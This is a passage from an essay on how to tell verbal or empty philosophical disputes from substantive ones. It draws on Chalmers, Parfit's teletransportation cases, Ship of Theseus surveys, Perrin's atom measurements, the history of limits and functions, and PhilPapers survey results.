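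The chance that two people belong to the same group is more informative than the number of groups, since some groups may be very small. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, this chance ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. People were mostly unaware of the differences, and tended to guess that about two thirds of others would agree with them, whether almost nobody did or nearly 80% did. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about the same animals and politicians, and the model estimated similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, for example, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful.

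None of these questions was about knowledge or free will. Marti and colleagues suggest that differences in meaning might underlie many classic philosophical questions, but they did not test this. Their groups may also reflect differences of opinion more than of meaning. Two people with different views of Joe Biden's policies may disagree about whether he is more like Richard Nixon or Ronald Reagan, but both use "Joe Biden" for the same man. If they argue about whether he is honest, their dispute is not about his name. So a 20% chance of sharing a concept in this sense does not mean an 80% chance of a verbal dispute.

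The finding that people overestimate agreement seems more likely to apply to philosophy, because it doesn't depend on a theory of what concepts are. Some other evidence is more direct. The linguist William Labov found in 1973 that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places and disagree most about unusual vessels. Philosophers often test their definitions on unusual cases, where such differences are most likely to show up. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman reported in 2020 that philosophers view knowledge differently from other people.

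People should suspect hidden differences in how they use a word when each side finds its own answer obvious and the other side's baffling. They can check by predicting each other's verdicts on cases they haven't discussed. Suppose two people disagree about whether a lucky guess can be knowledge. Each could write down what the other will say about a parrot that recites the date of a battle, and about a student who remembers the date but not where she learned it. If their predictions are wrong, they should find out how each uses "know" before arguing further.

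### Expecting a hidden nature behind a noun

When we have a noun, we tend to look for a single thing it names, with a nature we could discover. Sometimes this works, as when chemists found that gold is the element with 79 protons in its nucleus. But Chalmers thinks that most philosophical terms are associated with several interesting concepts, each suited to a different role, and he says that even in biology many different things deserve to be called "genes". Someone who insists on knowing which of them is really the gene may then be looking for a fact that does not exist.

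Questions about whether something is still the same thing can mislead us in a similar way. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit (1987) imagines a machine that destroys your body while recording the state of every cell. Another machine, on a distant planet, uses the record to build an exact copy of you, which he calls your Replica. It seems to remember your life and could finish the book you were writing. He then imagines a range of operations, the first replacing 1% of your cells with exact duplicates, the next 2%, and so on up to 100%.

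Most people think that "Will the resulting person be me?" must have a simple yes-or-no answer. The answer is clearly yes if the surgeons replace 1% of your cells, and seems to be no if they replace 100%, since a machine could have made the Replica while you were still alive to talk to it. So there would have to be some percentage at which replacing a few more cells determined whether you or someone else woke up. Parfit finds this very implausible, and adds that nobody could discover where the line fell, because the person who woke up would always believe that he was you.

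Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range the question is empty. If surgeons replace half your cells, we can call the resulting person you or a Replica, but these are two descriptions of the same events, and deciding between them is "a mere choice of words". He compares this to a club that stops meeting. Years later, several people form a club with the same name and rules. Someone who knows everything they did may still ask whether they revived the old club or started a new one, but there may be nothing more to find out. A court might still have to decide, for example if a former member had left the old club money.

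Parfit's earlier paper *Personal Identity* described cases in which we know the answer to every other question but have no idea how to answer the question about identity. This is a good sign that a question may be empty, but most questions about identity are not like this. For decades people argued about whether a woman called Anna Anderson was the Grand Duchess Anastasia of Russia. They lacked an important fact until 1994, when DNA tests showed that she was not related to the Russian imperial family.

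### The Ship of Theseus

We can more easily accept that a question is empty when it is not about our own survival. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, says that a wooden ship can still be the same ship after fifty years of repairs, even if none of the original wood is left. He also supposes that his gold watch is still the same watch after a month in pieces on a repairer's shelf. These two judgements conflict in Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century version of the Ship of Theseus puzzle. Someone replaces a ship's planks one by one, keeps the old planks, and later puts them back together in the same order. The puzzle is whether the ship of Theseus is the one with the continuous history or the one made of the original wood.

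Rose, Machery and colleagues, in *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle* (2020), asked 2,722 people in 22 countries about a modern version of the puzzle. John builds a rowboat called Drifter and replaces all its planks over thirty years. He then builds a second boat from the old planks. He has promised to lend Drifter to Suzy and Andy, but Suzy thinks Drifter is the repaired boat, while Andy thinks it is the one made from the old planks. Participants had to say which friend they agreed with and how certain they were.

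Of the 2,426 people who passed a comprehension question, 64% agreed with Suzy. The figure was 82% in Italy and 50% in Mongolia. In the Colombian sample, who were members of the indigenous Nasa people, 71% agreed with Andy. Those who agreed with Suzy and those who agreed with Andy both rated their certainty at about 79 out of 100 on average. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more evenly divided. Of those with the lowest score, 76% agreed with Suzy, compared with 58% of those with the highest.

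Rose and colleagues conclude that the case is a genuine puzzle, but that people can solve it to their own satisfaction. They think our concept of persistence contains two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, and that people weigh them differently. They do not try to determine which boat is actually Drifter. In *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020), Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues object that these tests provide no evidence about whether the case is a genuine puzzle. Their reason, as Dranseika explains in *Two Ships of Theseus*, is that the data show that people disagree with one another, but not that any one person feels inclined toward both answers.

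The disagreement between people matters more for working out whether the question is verbal. Suzy and Andy agree about the history of every plank. If they stopped using the name "Drifter" and the phrase "the same boat", it is hard to see what they could still disagree about. The survey fits this diagnosis but doesn't prove it, since people can also be confident and divided about a question of fact. Participants also couldn't answer "both" or "neither". If Suzy and Andy only want to know which boat they may borrow, they should ask John which one he meant.

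### The reply that identity is a further fact

The question about the Replica is less clearly empty. Parfit describes a rival view, the Ego Theory, on which a person continues to exist only if a particular subject of experiences, such as a soul, continues to exist. An Ego Theorist can reply that Parfit has left out some of the facts, because he has told us what happened to the cells and the memories but not what happened to the subject, which is what a patient would want to know before the operation. If the Ego Theorist is right, "you will wake up" and "only a Replica will wake up" describe two different possibilities, even when surgeons replace half the cells.

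*What Matters in Survival*, a set of lecture notes, draws the same contrast for a case in which one person divides into two. Someone who believes in Egos sees four possible outcomes: the Ego might stop existing, move to the first body, move to the second, or somehow inhabit both. Someone who thinks survival consists only in physical and psychological connections sees one outcome, which we can describe in several ways.

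Parfit's point that nobody could find the critical percentage does not refute the Ego Theory, because there may be facts we cannot discover. His main argument against the theory comes from patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Parfit thinks that such a patient can have two streams of consciousness at once, seeing only red in one and only blue in the other. A single Ego having all these experiences would not explain why they fall into two streams. The Ego Theorist would have to say that one person has two Egos, which Parfit finds much less plausible. He calls this a strong argument but not a refutation, and says he can imagine evidence that would have supported the Ego Theory.

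The question about the Replica is empty only if Parfit is right about what a person is, and whether he is right is a substantive question. Quine suggested that philosophers who rely on science fiction expect too much of words that people developed for ordinary needs. Parfit replies that our reactions to these cases are beliefs "not about our words, but about ourselves", and argues that some of them are false. Someone who insists that she either will or won't wake up on Mars may understand the word "I" well. To show that her question is empty, Parfit has to convince her that there is no further fact of the kind she believes in.

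### Wanting a prestigious word

People may also keep arguing about a definition because they want the word for their own view. Physicalists, for example, may like the name "physicalism" because it associates their view with the success of physics. In 2005 Chalmers gave a talk called "65,536 Definitions of Physicalism" at a conference on how to formulate the view. Sixteen yes-or-no choices would produce that many definitions (2¹⁶). Part of the talk was about a dispute at the conference between Janice Dowell and Jessica Wilson. Dowell has defended a version of physicalism₁, which allows the properties in a completed physics to be mental, and Wilson a version of physicalism₂, which does not.

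Once each view has its own name, Chalmers sees little left to dispute, except perhaps which view matters more for some purpose. A physicalist could reply that "physicalism" is a bedrock term, too basic to explain in other words. Chalmers thinks people can rarely defend a term this way. Suppose two people agree about everything they can say about a vehicle without using "car" or a related word, but disagree about whether it is a car. Their dispute is clearly verbal, and he thinks the same is true of the dispute over "physicalism".

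This explains why the dispute is verbal but not why people care about winning it. Prestige is a plausible explanation, because using two names would end the confusion, but only one side can keep the familiar name. In 1938 the philosopher C. L. Stevenson described persuasive definitions, which change a word's meaning while keeping its emotional force. Suppose people admire anyone they call cultured, and a speaker tells them that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. If they accept the definition, they may come to admire imaginative people without hearing any argument that imagination deserves it. Stevenson noted that words like "real" and "true" often introduce such definitions.

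One way to check whether the two sides are competing for a name's prestige is to offer both views new names that sound equally dull. If the two sides refuse and can't say what they would lose, they probably want the prestige. But a view's good reputation may also rest on evidence. If the success of physics supports physicalism, it may support one version better than the other. Whether it does is a substantive question, which philosophers can investigate by comparing physicalism₁ with physicalism₂, without deciding which should keep the name.

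### Agreeing on a sentence but not on its meaning

Assuming that other people share our concepts can also make a question look settled when it isn't. In 1864 an English court heard a case about cotton due to arrive from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships with that name had left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship, while the seller had meant the December one. Both sides had accepted the same words without agreeing on which cotton was for sale. The buyers refused the December cargo, and the court found in their favour.

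The same thing can happen in philosophy. Chalmers contrasts two definitions of freedom: the ability to do what one wants, and the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Suppose two members of a committee on sentencing agree that most adults act freely. One means that most adults can do what they want, and thinks that nobody is the ultimate origin of their choices. The other means that most adults are the ultimate origin of their choices. They may not notice that they disagree until they have to decide whether criminals deserve to suffer for what they have done.

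*Avoiding Conflict* (2021) argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing in their concepts, so a smooth conversation is not good evidence that people mean the same thing. The committee members could check whether they do by each naming something their sentence rules out. One might say it rules out that most adults are acting under threat, and the other that events before people's birth fix all their choices. Often such a difference does no harm. Two people can agree to meet at noon without agreeing about what time is.

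### Signs of an inflated question

These signs can help someone notice that a question is verbal or empty, or that an agreement is only verbal. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Each side finds its own answer obvious and the other's baffling | They use a word differently | One side has made a mistake. In the Monty Hall puzzle, many people find it obvious that switching doors makes no difference, but switching doubles the chance of winning |
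| People seem to know all the facts but still ask whether something is the same | The question is empty | They are missing a fact, as people were when they argued about Anna Anderson |
| People who think more carefully are more divided | They give several criteria different weights | The question is hard, and careful people notice more of the difficulties |
| Nobody can restate the question without the contested noun | Only the word is in dispute | The concept may be too basic to explain in other terms, as Chalmers thinks consciousness is |
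| Both sides refuse a neutral label | They want the word's prestige | The word has practical consequences, as "torture" does in a treaty |
| Someone says what X "really" is | She is recommending a definition | She is saying whether something is genuine, like a jeweller who says that a ring is really gold |
| People accept the same sentence but draw different conclusions from it | They understand it differently | They understand it in the same way but disagree about other facts |

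## How real questions get dismissed as verbal

Someone who has learned to spot verbal disputes may see them where there are none. The mistake usually starts with a reasonable suspicion. They may notice that nobody can state the disagreement without the contested word, that nobody can think of evidence that would settle it, that a theory would be useful even if it were false, or that the two sides have clearly adopted different definitions. These features are common in verbal disputes and matters of choice, but they are also found in substantive questions.

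### When the test runs out of words

Suppose Rosa thinks mice are conscious and Tim thinks they aren't, although they agree about how mice behave and how their brains work. To apply the method of elimination, they stop using the word "conscious". Rosa can still say that mice have experiences, or that there is something it is like to be a mouse. But these phrases are close in meaning to "conscious", so they have to give them up too. Once Rosa and Tim have given up every word for experience, they can't state any disagreement.

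Ann and Ben had good reason to call their dispute verbal, because they had nothing left to disagree about without the word "planet". Chalmers thinks it would be hasty to say the same about Rosa and Tim's dispute over mice. If mice have no experiences, a mouse in a trap isn't suffering, and it is hard to believe that this depends on how people use a word. Rosa and Tim may have run out of words for stating their disagreement, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If their disagreement is real, it is a bedrock dispute, a substantive dispute over a concept so basic that nobody can state it in more basic terms. He suspects that some disputes about what people ought to do are also bedrock disputes.

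Rosa and Tim might find that they disagree about behaviour, such as whether injured mice prefer water that contains a painkiller. But Chalmers distinguishes the evidence for a claim from what is at issue in it. People who ask whether Oswald killed Kennedy are asking, in part, whether he fired the shots. The mice's preference is only evidence about whether they feel pain, so Tim could accept that they prefer the painkiller and still deny that they feel anything.

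People could exempt any verbal dispute from the test by calling its key word bedrock, but Chalmers thinks they can rarely justify this, as the example of "car" showed. Even some words for basic features of the physical world aren't bedrock. Physicists may have no deeper explanation of an electron's spin, but if two of them agreed about everything that spin does, such as how it affects an electron's path through a magnet, they could disagree only about the word "spin".

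Chalmers lists other candidates for bedrock concepts, including existence, position in space and time, "I" and "now", and just possibly explanation. One sign of a bedrock concept is that philosophers keep using it to analyse other concepts but haven't managed to analyse it. He admits this sign is fallible, since somebody may still find an analysis.

#### Dennett's contrary verdict

Daniel Dennett thinks consciousness is no exception. On his view, once we know what a creature can discriminate, remember and report, and whether it has thoughts about its own thoughts, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty. If biologists answered those questions about mice, Rosa and Tim would have nothing left to find out.

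Chalmers appeals to arguments that a complete physical account would leave something out. In one, which Frank Jackson published in 1982, a scientist called Mary has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she does, there are facts about experience that she couldn't work out from everything she already knew.

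Dennett replies that we have failed to imagine somebody who knows every physical fact. In his version, Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a blue banana, and she says at once that it is the wrong colour. She can tell because she has already worked out how each colour would affect her, including the thoughts it would prompt. A defender of the original argument can answer that recognizing blue by its effects is different from knowing beforehand what it would look like.

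Dennett and Chalmers could apply the method of elimination together, agree on every step, and find that no disagreement remains once they ban the words for experience. Chalmers would conclude that they had reached bedrock, and Dennett would conclude that the question was empty. The method gives the same result whether the question is bedrock or empty, so they can't use it to settle which of them is right. They need arguments about consciousness itself, like the one about Mary.

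Hirsch's principle of charity doesn't help either. Suppose there are two thoughtful, well-informed communities. Everyone in one says that only humans are conscious, and everyone in the other says that flies are too. A charitable interpreter would conclude that they use the word differently, perhaps for self-awareness in one and for the ability to detect things in the other. Chalmers thinks this is often a sensible way to interpret expressions like "go round", which get their meaning from their connections with others, such as "north of" and "in front of". But he suggests that we grasp bedrock concepts more directly. If consciousness is one of them, both communities could have the same concept, and one could simply be wrong about flies. This explains how charity might mislead us, but it doesn't show that consciousness is a bedrock concept.

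#### The holist's objection

Chalmers also considers the holist, who denies that any concept is more basic than the rest. The idea of bedrock assumes that some disputes underlie others. For example, a dispute about whether mice see anything might depend on whether they are conscious, but not the other way round. The holist thinks we can explain either dispute in terms of the other. On this view, our concepts form a web, and people can begin or end the method of elimination anywhere in it.

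Chalmers has no conclusive argument against the holist, but he replies that even if no concept is more basic than another, a whole family of words can be indispensable. Rosa and Tim can replace "conscious" with "see" or "feel", but they can't state their disagreement without using some word for experience. A holist can accept this but still has to decide whether the disagreement is real, even after giving up the idea of a single basic concept.

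We can avoid dismissing a bedrock dispute by asking the person who calls it verbal to say what each side means. James could do this for "going round". If Rosa means that mice react to their surroundings and Tim means that they can't reflect on their own thoughts, their dispute is verbal. But if both insist that the question is whether mice feel anything, and nobody can find a second meaning, their inability to put the question in other words is no evidence that the dispute is verbal.

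### When nobody can find the answer

Some questions seem empty because we have no idea how to answer them. One is whether there are tables or only particles arranged like a table, which is part of a wider dispute about composite objects (objects made of smaller parts). Someone who believes in tables and a nihilist, who accepts only the particles, both expect to bump into something if they cross the room in the dark, and no experiment could show which of them is right.

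Most critics have concluded from this lack of evidence that something is wrong with the question. Sider (2009), in *Ontological Realism*, points out that one might instead expect it to make philosophers doubt that we can know the answer. The critics may be right, but they need a further argument, because a question can have an answer that nobody will ever know. For example, no one will find out whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon.

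Sider mentions Karen Bennett as an exception. In Manley and colleagues' collection *Metametaphysics* (2009), she distinguishes three reasons for dismissing a dispute about whether things of some kind exist:

- antirealism: there is no fact of the matter;
- semanticism: the two sides give some word different meanings and talk past each other;
- epistemicism: one side is right, but there is little justification for believing either.

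A verbal dispute is easy to confuse with one where there is no fact of the matter. In one of Bennett's examples, a man uses the word "telephone" for leprechauns and therefore says that there are no telephones. His dispute with an ordinary speaker is verbal, but there is a fact of the matter, and what he says is false in English. A dispute about Caesar's hairs would not be verbal, because both sides would understand the question.

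Bennett argues that the dispute about composite objects is not verbal. If it were, the sentence "If there are particles arranged like a table, there is a table" would have to be true by definition in the language of people who believe in such objects. She says it can't be, because a definition can't guarantee that the world contains an additional object. Thomasson would reply that the rules for using "table" don't require an additional object, only particles in the right arrangement. So Bennett's argument will persuade only people who already think that a table would be something more than the arranged particles.

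She thinks we have little ground for choosing a side because both sides play down their differences. The believer says that a table is nothing over and above its particles, so accepting one is only a small further commitment. The nihilist says that he can describe the furniture just as well as particles "arranged tablewise". As a result, an objection to one view often applies to the other. If we remove a table's particles one at a time, the believer has to say when the table stops existing, and the nihilist has to say when they stop being arranged tablewise. The nihilist's world contains fewer objects, but he needs more complicated predicates to describe it, so neither view is clearly simpler.

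Bennett's argument is compatible with antirealism, which she leaves aside, and she doesn't claim to have shown that there is a fact of the matter. *Why Composition Matters* (Bailey and Brenner 2021) defends the dispute more directly, rejecting the charge that disputes over composite objects are unimportant or lack substance. *Defending Substantivism About Disputes* also argues that the dispute is substantive, but leaves open whether it is important, since a substantive dispute can be trivial.

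Critics sometimes treat the length of a dispute as evidence that it has no answer. Billon and Vellozzo, in *What is the Point of Persistent Disputes?*, reply that the same reasoning would once have shown that looking for a proof of Fermat's last theorem was pointless. Andrew Wiles found one in the 1990s, after mathematicians had searched for more than 350 years. But they think a better argument against long disputes is available. Mathematicians who hadn't proved the theorem mostly knew that they hadn't, whereas philosophers on both sides of a long dispute think they have the answer. If both sides are reasonable and have the same evidence, it is puzzling that the side that is right can't convince the other in several decades. One explanation is that they are talking past each other.

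This is a good reason to check for a difference in meaning, but there are other explanations, such as bias or evidence that one side can't share. We can also ask the critic what would be different if one side were right, and how anyone could find out. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte said that we would never learn what the stars are made of. He had no answer to the second question, but he could have answered the first by saying that a star might contain iron or not. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to identify the elements in the sun from its light. In disputes about composite objects, it is much harder to say what would be different without repeating the disputed words, so there is more reason to suspect that the dispute is verbal.

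### When a theory looks merely convenient

Before 1900, many scientists used atoms in their calculations without believing in them. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach regarded atoms as a mental aid for organizing observations, much like a mathematical formula. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wanted to base science on energy instead. In 1900 Poincaré wrote that a physicist would get the same results whether he assumed that matter was continuous or made of atoms, though one assumption might make the work harder. In his view, experiments that confirmed those results wouldn't show that atoms were real.

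This was a reasonable attitude at the time. Hydrogen and oxygen combine to form water in a ratio of about 1 to 8 by weight, and a chemist can use this figure without asking why it holds. Demopoulos (2011) adds in *On Extending "Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology" to the Realism/Instrumentalism Controversy* that the early atomic theories let scientists set important quantities more or less as they liked. If people can adjust a theory to fit whatever they observe, it may well be only a convenient summary of their observations.

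#### Counting molecules

In 1905 Albert Einstein showed how to use Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid, to test whether matter was made of molecules. If water consists of moving molecules, they will hit a grain unevenly from different sides and push it about. Einstein calculated how far. His formula gives Avogadro's number, N, which is the number of molecules in about two grams of hydrogen gas:

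N = RTt / (3πηad²)

Here R is a constant known from experiments on gases, T is the temperature, t is the time, η is the liquid's viscosity (how thick it is), a is the grain's radius and d² is the average squared distance that grains drift in one direction. An experimenter can measure everything on the right without seeing a molecule. If N is about 6 × 10²³, a grain a thousandth of a millimetre wide in water should typically drift about six thousandths of a millimetre in a minute. If N were four times as large, the grain would drift half as far.

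The French physicist Jean Perrin tested this with grains of gamboge, a yellow resin that painters use. He also measured how the grains spread out at different heights, and compared his results with others' work on gases, light and radioactivity. His book *Les Atomes* (1913) lists more than a dozen values for Avogadro's number, all between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is about 6.02 × 10²³. The table shows some of Perrin's figures.

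| What scientists measured | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| How grains in water spread out by height | 6.83 |
| How far grains in water drift | 6.88 |
| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point, where liquid and gas become indistinguishable | 7.5 |
| Light from a hot black body | 6.4 |
| Helium that radium produces | 6.4 |

Without molecules, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for measurements of drifting resin and decaying radium to agree so nearly. The agreement also removed the old complaint that atomists could choose their quantities freely.

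Demopoulos thinks the experiments were decisive for a second reason. Ostwald's rival programme relied on the second law of thermodynamics, under which nobody can turn the heat of a liquid at a uniform temperature into work without some other change. But Perrin observed that a grain heavier than water sometimes rises by itself, using a little of the water's heat to do so. The law is therefore only statistical, as one would expect if heat is the motion of molecules. So it did make a difference whether a physicist assumed that matter was made of atoms, which Poincaré had denied in 1900 but later came to accept.

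In the 1908 preface to a new edition of his chemistry textbook, Ostwald also accepted that there was now experimental proof that matter consists of separate particles. He cited Perrin's work and J. J. Thomson's on charged particles in gases. Mach never withdrew his objections in print. In 1910 he wrote that if physicists had to believe in atoms, he would rather not be called a physicist.

#### Whether the case refutes Carnap

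The philosopher Penelope Maddy uses this episode against Carnap. As she reads him, anyone who didn't yet have the word "atom" and rules for using it would have to make a practical decision about whether to adopt a new linguistic framework. But Einstein and Perrin, using methods that scientists already accepted, found evidence that atoms exist, not just that it was convenient to talk about them.

Demopoulos agrees with her about the evidence but doesn't think it undermines Carnap's distinction. Carnap's essay doesn't discuss atoms, and Demopoulos suggests that "Are atoms real?" can express two questions. One is whether matter is made of atoms, an internal question that Einstein and Perrin answered. The other is what it means for any scientific theory to be true. Realists think a theory may be false even if we are fully justified in asserting it, whereas instrumentalists, on his account, equate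 its truth with our being justified in asserting it. This second question is external, because both sides can accept everything in Perrin's table.

He also explains why the first question once looked external. People may think scientific methods can't settle a question because those methods don't address that kind of question, or because they will never produce a clear verdict. The second reason is a guess about the future of science, which in this case was wrong. This defence supports Carnap's distinction better than it supports his later work, where he suggested replacing the question of whether unobservable things are real with the question of whether to prefer a language with words for them. Demopoulos objects that this would again make the existence of atoms, which are unobservable, a matter of linguistic preference.

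When someone says that a theory is only a convenient way of speaking, we can ask whether she means that no evidence could count for or against it, or only that she doesn't expect any. It also helps to look for a situation in which the theory and its rival predict different things, even if nobody can observe it yet. There is no such situation for decimal and binary notation, because the number of sheep in a field is the same whichever we use to write it. But the theory that matter is made of atoms and the theory that it is continuous predicted different motions for a tiny grain of resin suspended in water.

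### When a search for a definition looks like word-play

Even a dispute that is openly about a definition can lead to discoveries. Early users of calculus found the slope of the curve y = x² by increasing x by a small amount h. The slope between the old point and the new one is ((x + h)² − x²)/h, which simplifies to 2x + h. They then dropped the h, leaving 2x. In 1734 George Berkeley objected that they had assumed h wasn't zero in order to divide by it, then treated it as zero.

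Mathematicians later answered this objection by defining limits precisely. A sequence has the limit L if, however small a distance we choose, all the terms from some point on are within that distance of L. The definition for slopes is similar. The slope 2x + h differs from 2x by h, so we can bring it as close to 2x as we like by making h small enough, without ever setting h to zero.

Chalmers gives the analysis of the concept of a limit as an example of progress that was clearly not just verbal. He considers it substantive because limits have so many roles in mathematics, such as defining continuous functions and slopes. Mathematicians had to discover which property could fill those roles, and they would have made the same discovery if they had called it something other than a "limit".

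One discovery concerned infinite sums. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy claimed that if we add up infinitely many continuous functions (roughly, functions whose graphs have no gaps) and the sum has a limit at every point, the result is continuous. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel gave an apparent exception:

sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …

Between −π and π, this series adds up to x/2. Just below π the total is close to π/2, but at π every term is zero, so the total drops to zero. The precise definition of a limit shows what went wrong. For any single x below π, enough terms will bring us within, say, 0.01 of the total. But the closer x is to π, the more terms we need, so no one number of terms is enough for every x. If for each distance we choose, however small, there is one number of terms that is enough for every x, the sum has to be continuous. Mathematicians now call this condition uniform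 convergence. Some historians think that Cauchy had a stricter condition like this in mind. If so, Abel's disagreement with him was partly verbal, but the difference between the two conditions was still worth finding.

#### The long dispute over functions

Billon and Vellozzo use a related dispute to argue that people can make theoretical progress by debating definitions. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mathematicians disagreed about whether every function is continuous except at a finite number of points, and whether every continuous function has a slope except at a finite number of points. In 1829, Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet described an apparent exception to the first claim, a function that equals 1 for every fraction and 0 for every other number, so it is continuous nowhere. In 1872, Karl Weierstrass presented an apparent exception to the second claim, a function that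 is continuous everywhere but has no slope anywhere.

Some mathematicians denied that these "monsters" were really functions, because they thought a function had to have a formula or a curve that someone could draw. Others accepted any rule that assigns one value to each number. Billon and Vellozzo give two reasons for thinking that the dispute wasn't merely verbal, though it looks like one about the word "function". Many mathematicians already distinguished these kinds of function by 1870, yet they continued to argue for decades. The dispute also ended with new mathematics, including set theory, and not just an agreement about terminology.

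The first reason is not very strong by itself. Dirichlet reportedly said that his own example didn't deserve the name "function", and people can keep arguing over a name after they have distinguished its senses. The new mathematics is better evidence. Henri Lebesgue still maintained in 1905 that true functions have formulas, although his own theory of integration applied to some of the monsters. Mathematicians could find out what the broader definition was good for only by working with it, and the results surprised them. A definition that seemed useless in one decade might prove fruitful in the next. Billon and Vellozzo think this explains why reasonable people with the same evidence can disagree for so long.

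A conventionalist would say that mathematicians merely adopted a useful definition, so the progress was practical and nobody discovered what a function really is. The conventionalist seems right about the definition. Once we separate the meanings, everyone can agree that Dirichlet's example is a function in the broad sense but not in the narrower ones. Which sense should have the name is a matter of choice. But mathematicians could not choose whether the broad concept was consistent, or which theorems they could prove with it. If they had dismissed the whole dispute as word-play in 1870, they might have stopped looking for those theorems.

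To avoid this mistake, we can ask what each definition would let people prove, explain or predict. If the answers are the same, as they would be if mathematicians only swapped the words "function" and "relation", the dispute is only about terminology. If nobody knows the answers yet, it is too early to say whether the dispute is verbal.

### What a deflationary verdict has to show

Bennett says that someone who calls a dispute pointless has to explain what is wrong with it, and that finding it boring isn't enough. She doesn't much care how many commas there are in Shakespeare's original manuscripts, but she doesn't think this means there is no answer. The explanation matters because each way of dismissing a dispute involves a different claim and needs different support.

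| Verdict | What would support it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The dispute is verbal | Two meanings, with signs that each side would accept the other's claim once it understood it | Nobody can restate the disagreement |
| There is no fact of the matter | A reason why neither answer could be true | Nobody can find out which answer is true |
| The answer depends on the framework | Rules from which each answer follows, and a reason to think that neither set describes the subject better | Each side finds its own way of speaking convenient |
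| It is a matter of choice | Agreement on the facts, including what each option would allow people to explain or prove | The two sides use different definitions |

The claim that a question is verbal could be wrong, so it needs some evidence, just as an answer to the question does. But it doesn't require proof that nobody could ever find a real disagreement. By that standard, we would still have to take the squirrel dispute seriously, in case one of the campers had something in mind that he couldn't express. James did enough by describing two senses of "going round" and showing that both sides could accept both answers.

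A critic can't show that Rosa and Tim's dispute about mice is empty just by pointing out that they can't state it in other words. Dennett goes further by arguing that a complete account of what a creature can do would leave nothing about its experience unexplained, and by trying to explain why it seems to us that something would be missing. If he is right, he can dismiss the question of whether mice are conscious once biologists have told us everything that mice can do, but if he is wrong, we might still not know whether a mouse in a trap feels anything.

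## What to do when the kind of question is uncertain

Other philosophers also disagree about what kind of question Dennett and Chalmers face, and a large survey gives some idea of how they divide. For *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) invited 7,685 philosophers to answer between 50 and 100 questions, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed the survey in late 2020. One question was whether there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, roughly the problem of explaining why brain processes come with experience. Of those who answered, 62.4% said yes and 29.8% said no.

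Some of the survey's other questions are even more directly about what kind of question something is. One is whether the continuum hypothesis has a determinate truth value. The hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. Mathematicians could add an axiom that settles it, but philosophers disagree about whether this would be a discovery or a choice.

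| Question | Main answers | Other |
|---|---|---|
| What is the right view of questions about existence? | Heavyweight realism 38.6%, deflationary realism 28.1%, anti-realism 11.9% | 21.6% |
| Is the continuum hypothesis determinately true or false? | Yes 37.7%, no 28.7% | 33.7% |
| When do objects make up a further object? | Sometimes 35.0%, always 27.4%, never 8.2% | 30.1% |
| Does a person survive teletransportation in new matter? | No 40.1%, yes 35.2% | 24.8% |
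| What should we do with race categories? | Eliminate them 40.4%, revise them 32.3%, preserve them 8.2% | 20.8% |

Roughly speaking, heavyweight realists agree with Sider that questions about existence have deep answers, while deflationary realists agree with Thomasson that the answers are easier to find. Neither group is a majority. The question about race categories is about what to do, and a separate question was about what race is. Only 15.0% said that race is unreal, while 40.4% would eliminate the categories, so many philosophers seem to treat the two questions separately.

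Respondents could also reply that there was no fact of the matter or that the question was too unclear to answer, as an essay in The Point mentions. The published tables group these replies under "Other" with alternative views and undecided answers, so the last column gives only an upper limit on how many people gave them. At most 24.8% replied that there was no fact of the matter about surviving teletransportation, and the true share may be much smaller.

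Even an exact count of these replies would be a poor guide to how philosophers classify a question. Someone who agrees with Parfit that the question about teletransportation is empty may still answer "yes" because she finds that description more convenient. "Too unclear" could mean that a word is ambiguous or that the survey left out details. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept that the options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and that some people overlooked the alternatives. They also say that answers about gender, like many others in the survey, partly reflect how words are defined. Most respondents belonged to the analytic tradition, and those who chose to reply may differ from those who didn't.

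### Being uncertain and being undecided

The PhilPapers survey included "agnostic/undecided" among its possible replies, a label that covers two states of mind. A traveller who doesn't know whether her train leaves at 9:10 or 9:40 is uncertain about a fact, which she can check in a timetable. If she can't choose between the mountains and the sea, she is undecided, and a timetable won't help her choose.

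Someone who is uncertain about a fact needs evidence, and can express the uncertainty as a probability until the evidence is complete, whereas someone who is undecided needs reasons and then has to make a decision. If an astronomer had said, the day before the vote on Pluto, that she was 60% sure a planet must clear its orbital zone, she might have been predicting the vote or guessing how people already used the word. But if she was only wondering which definition to support, the 60% was not a probability of anything. Tossing a coin is a sensible way to end indecision between two equally attractive holidays, but it would be reckless to use one to settle whether a bridge can carry a lorry.

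Wei Dai and Lukas Gloor have argued about which of these states philosophers are in when they can't agree on how to reason. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes how puzzles about probability led him to decision theory, which led him to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. He cares about it partly because he worries that AI systems will be bad at philosophy, and he admits that he isn't making much progress alone.

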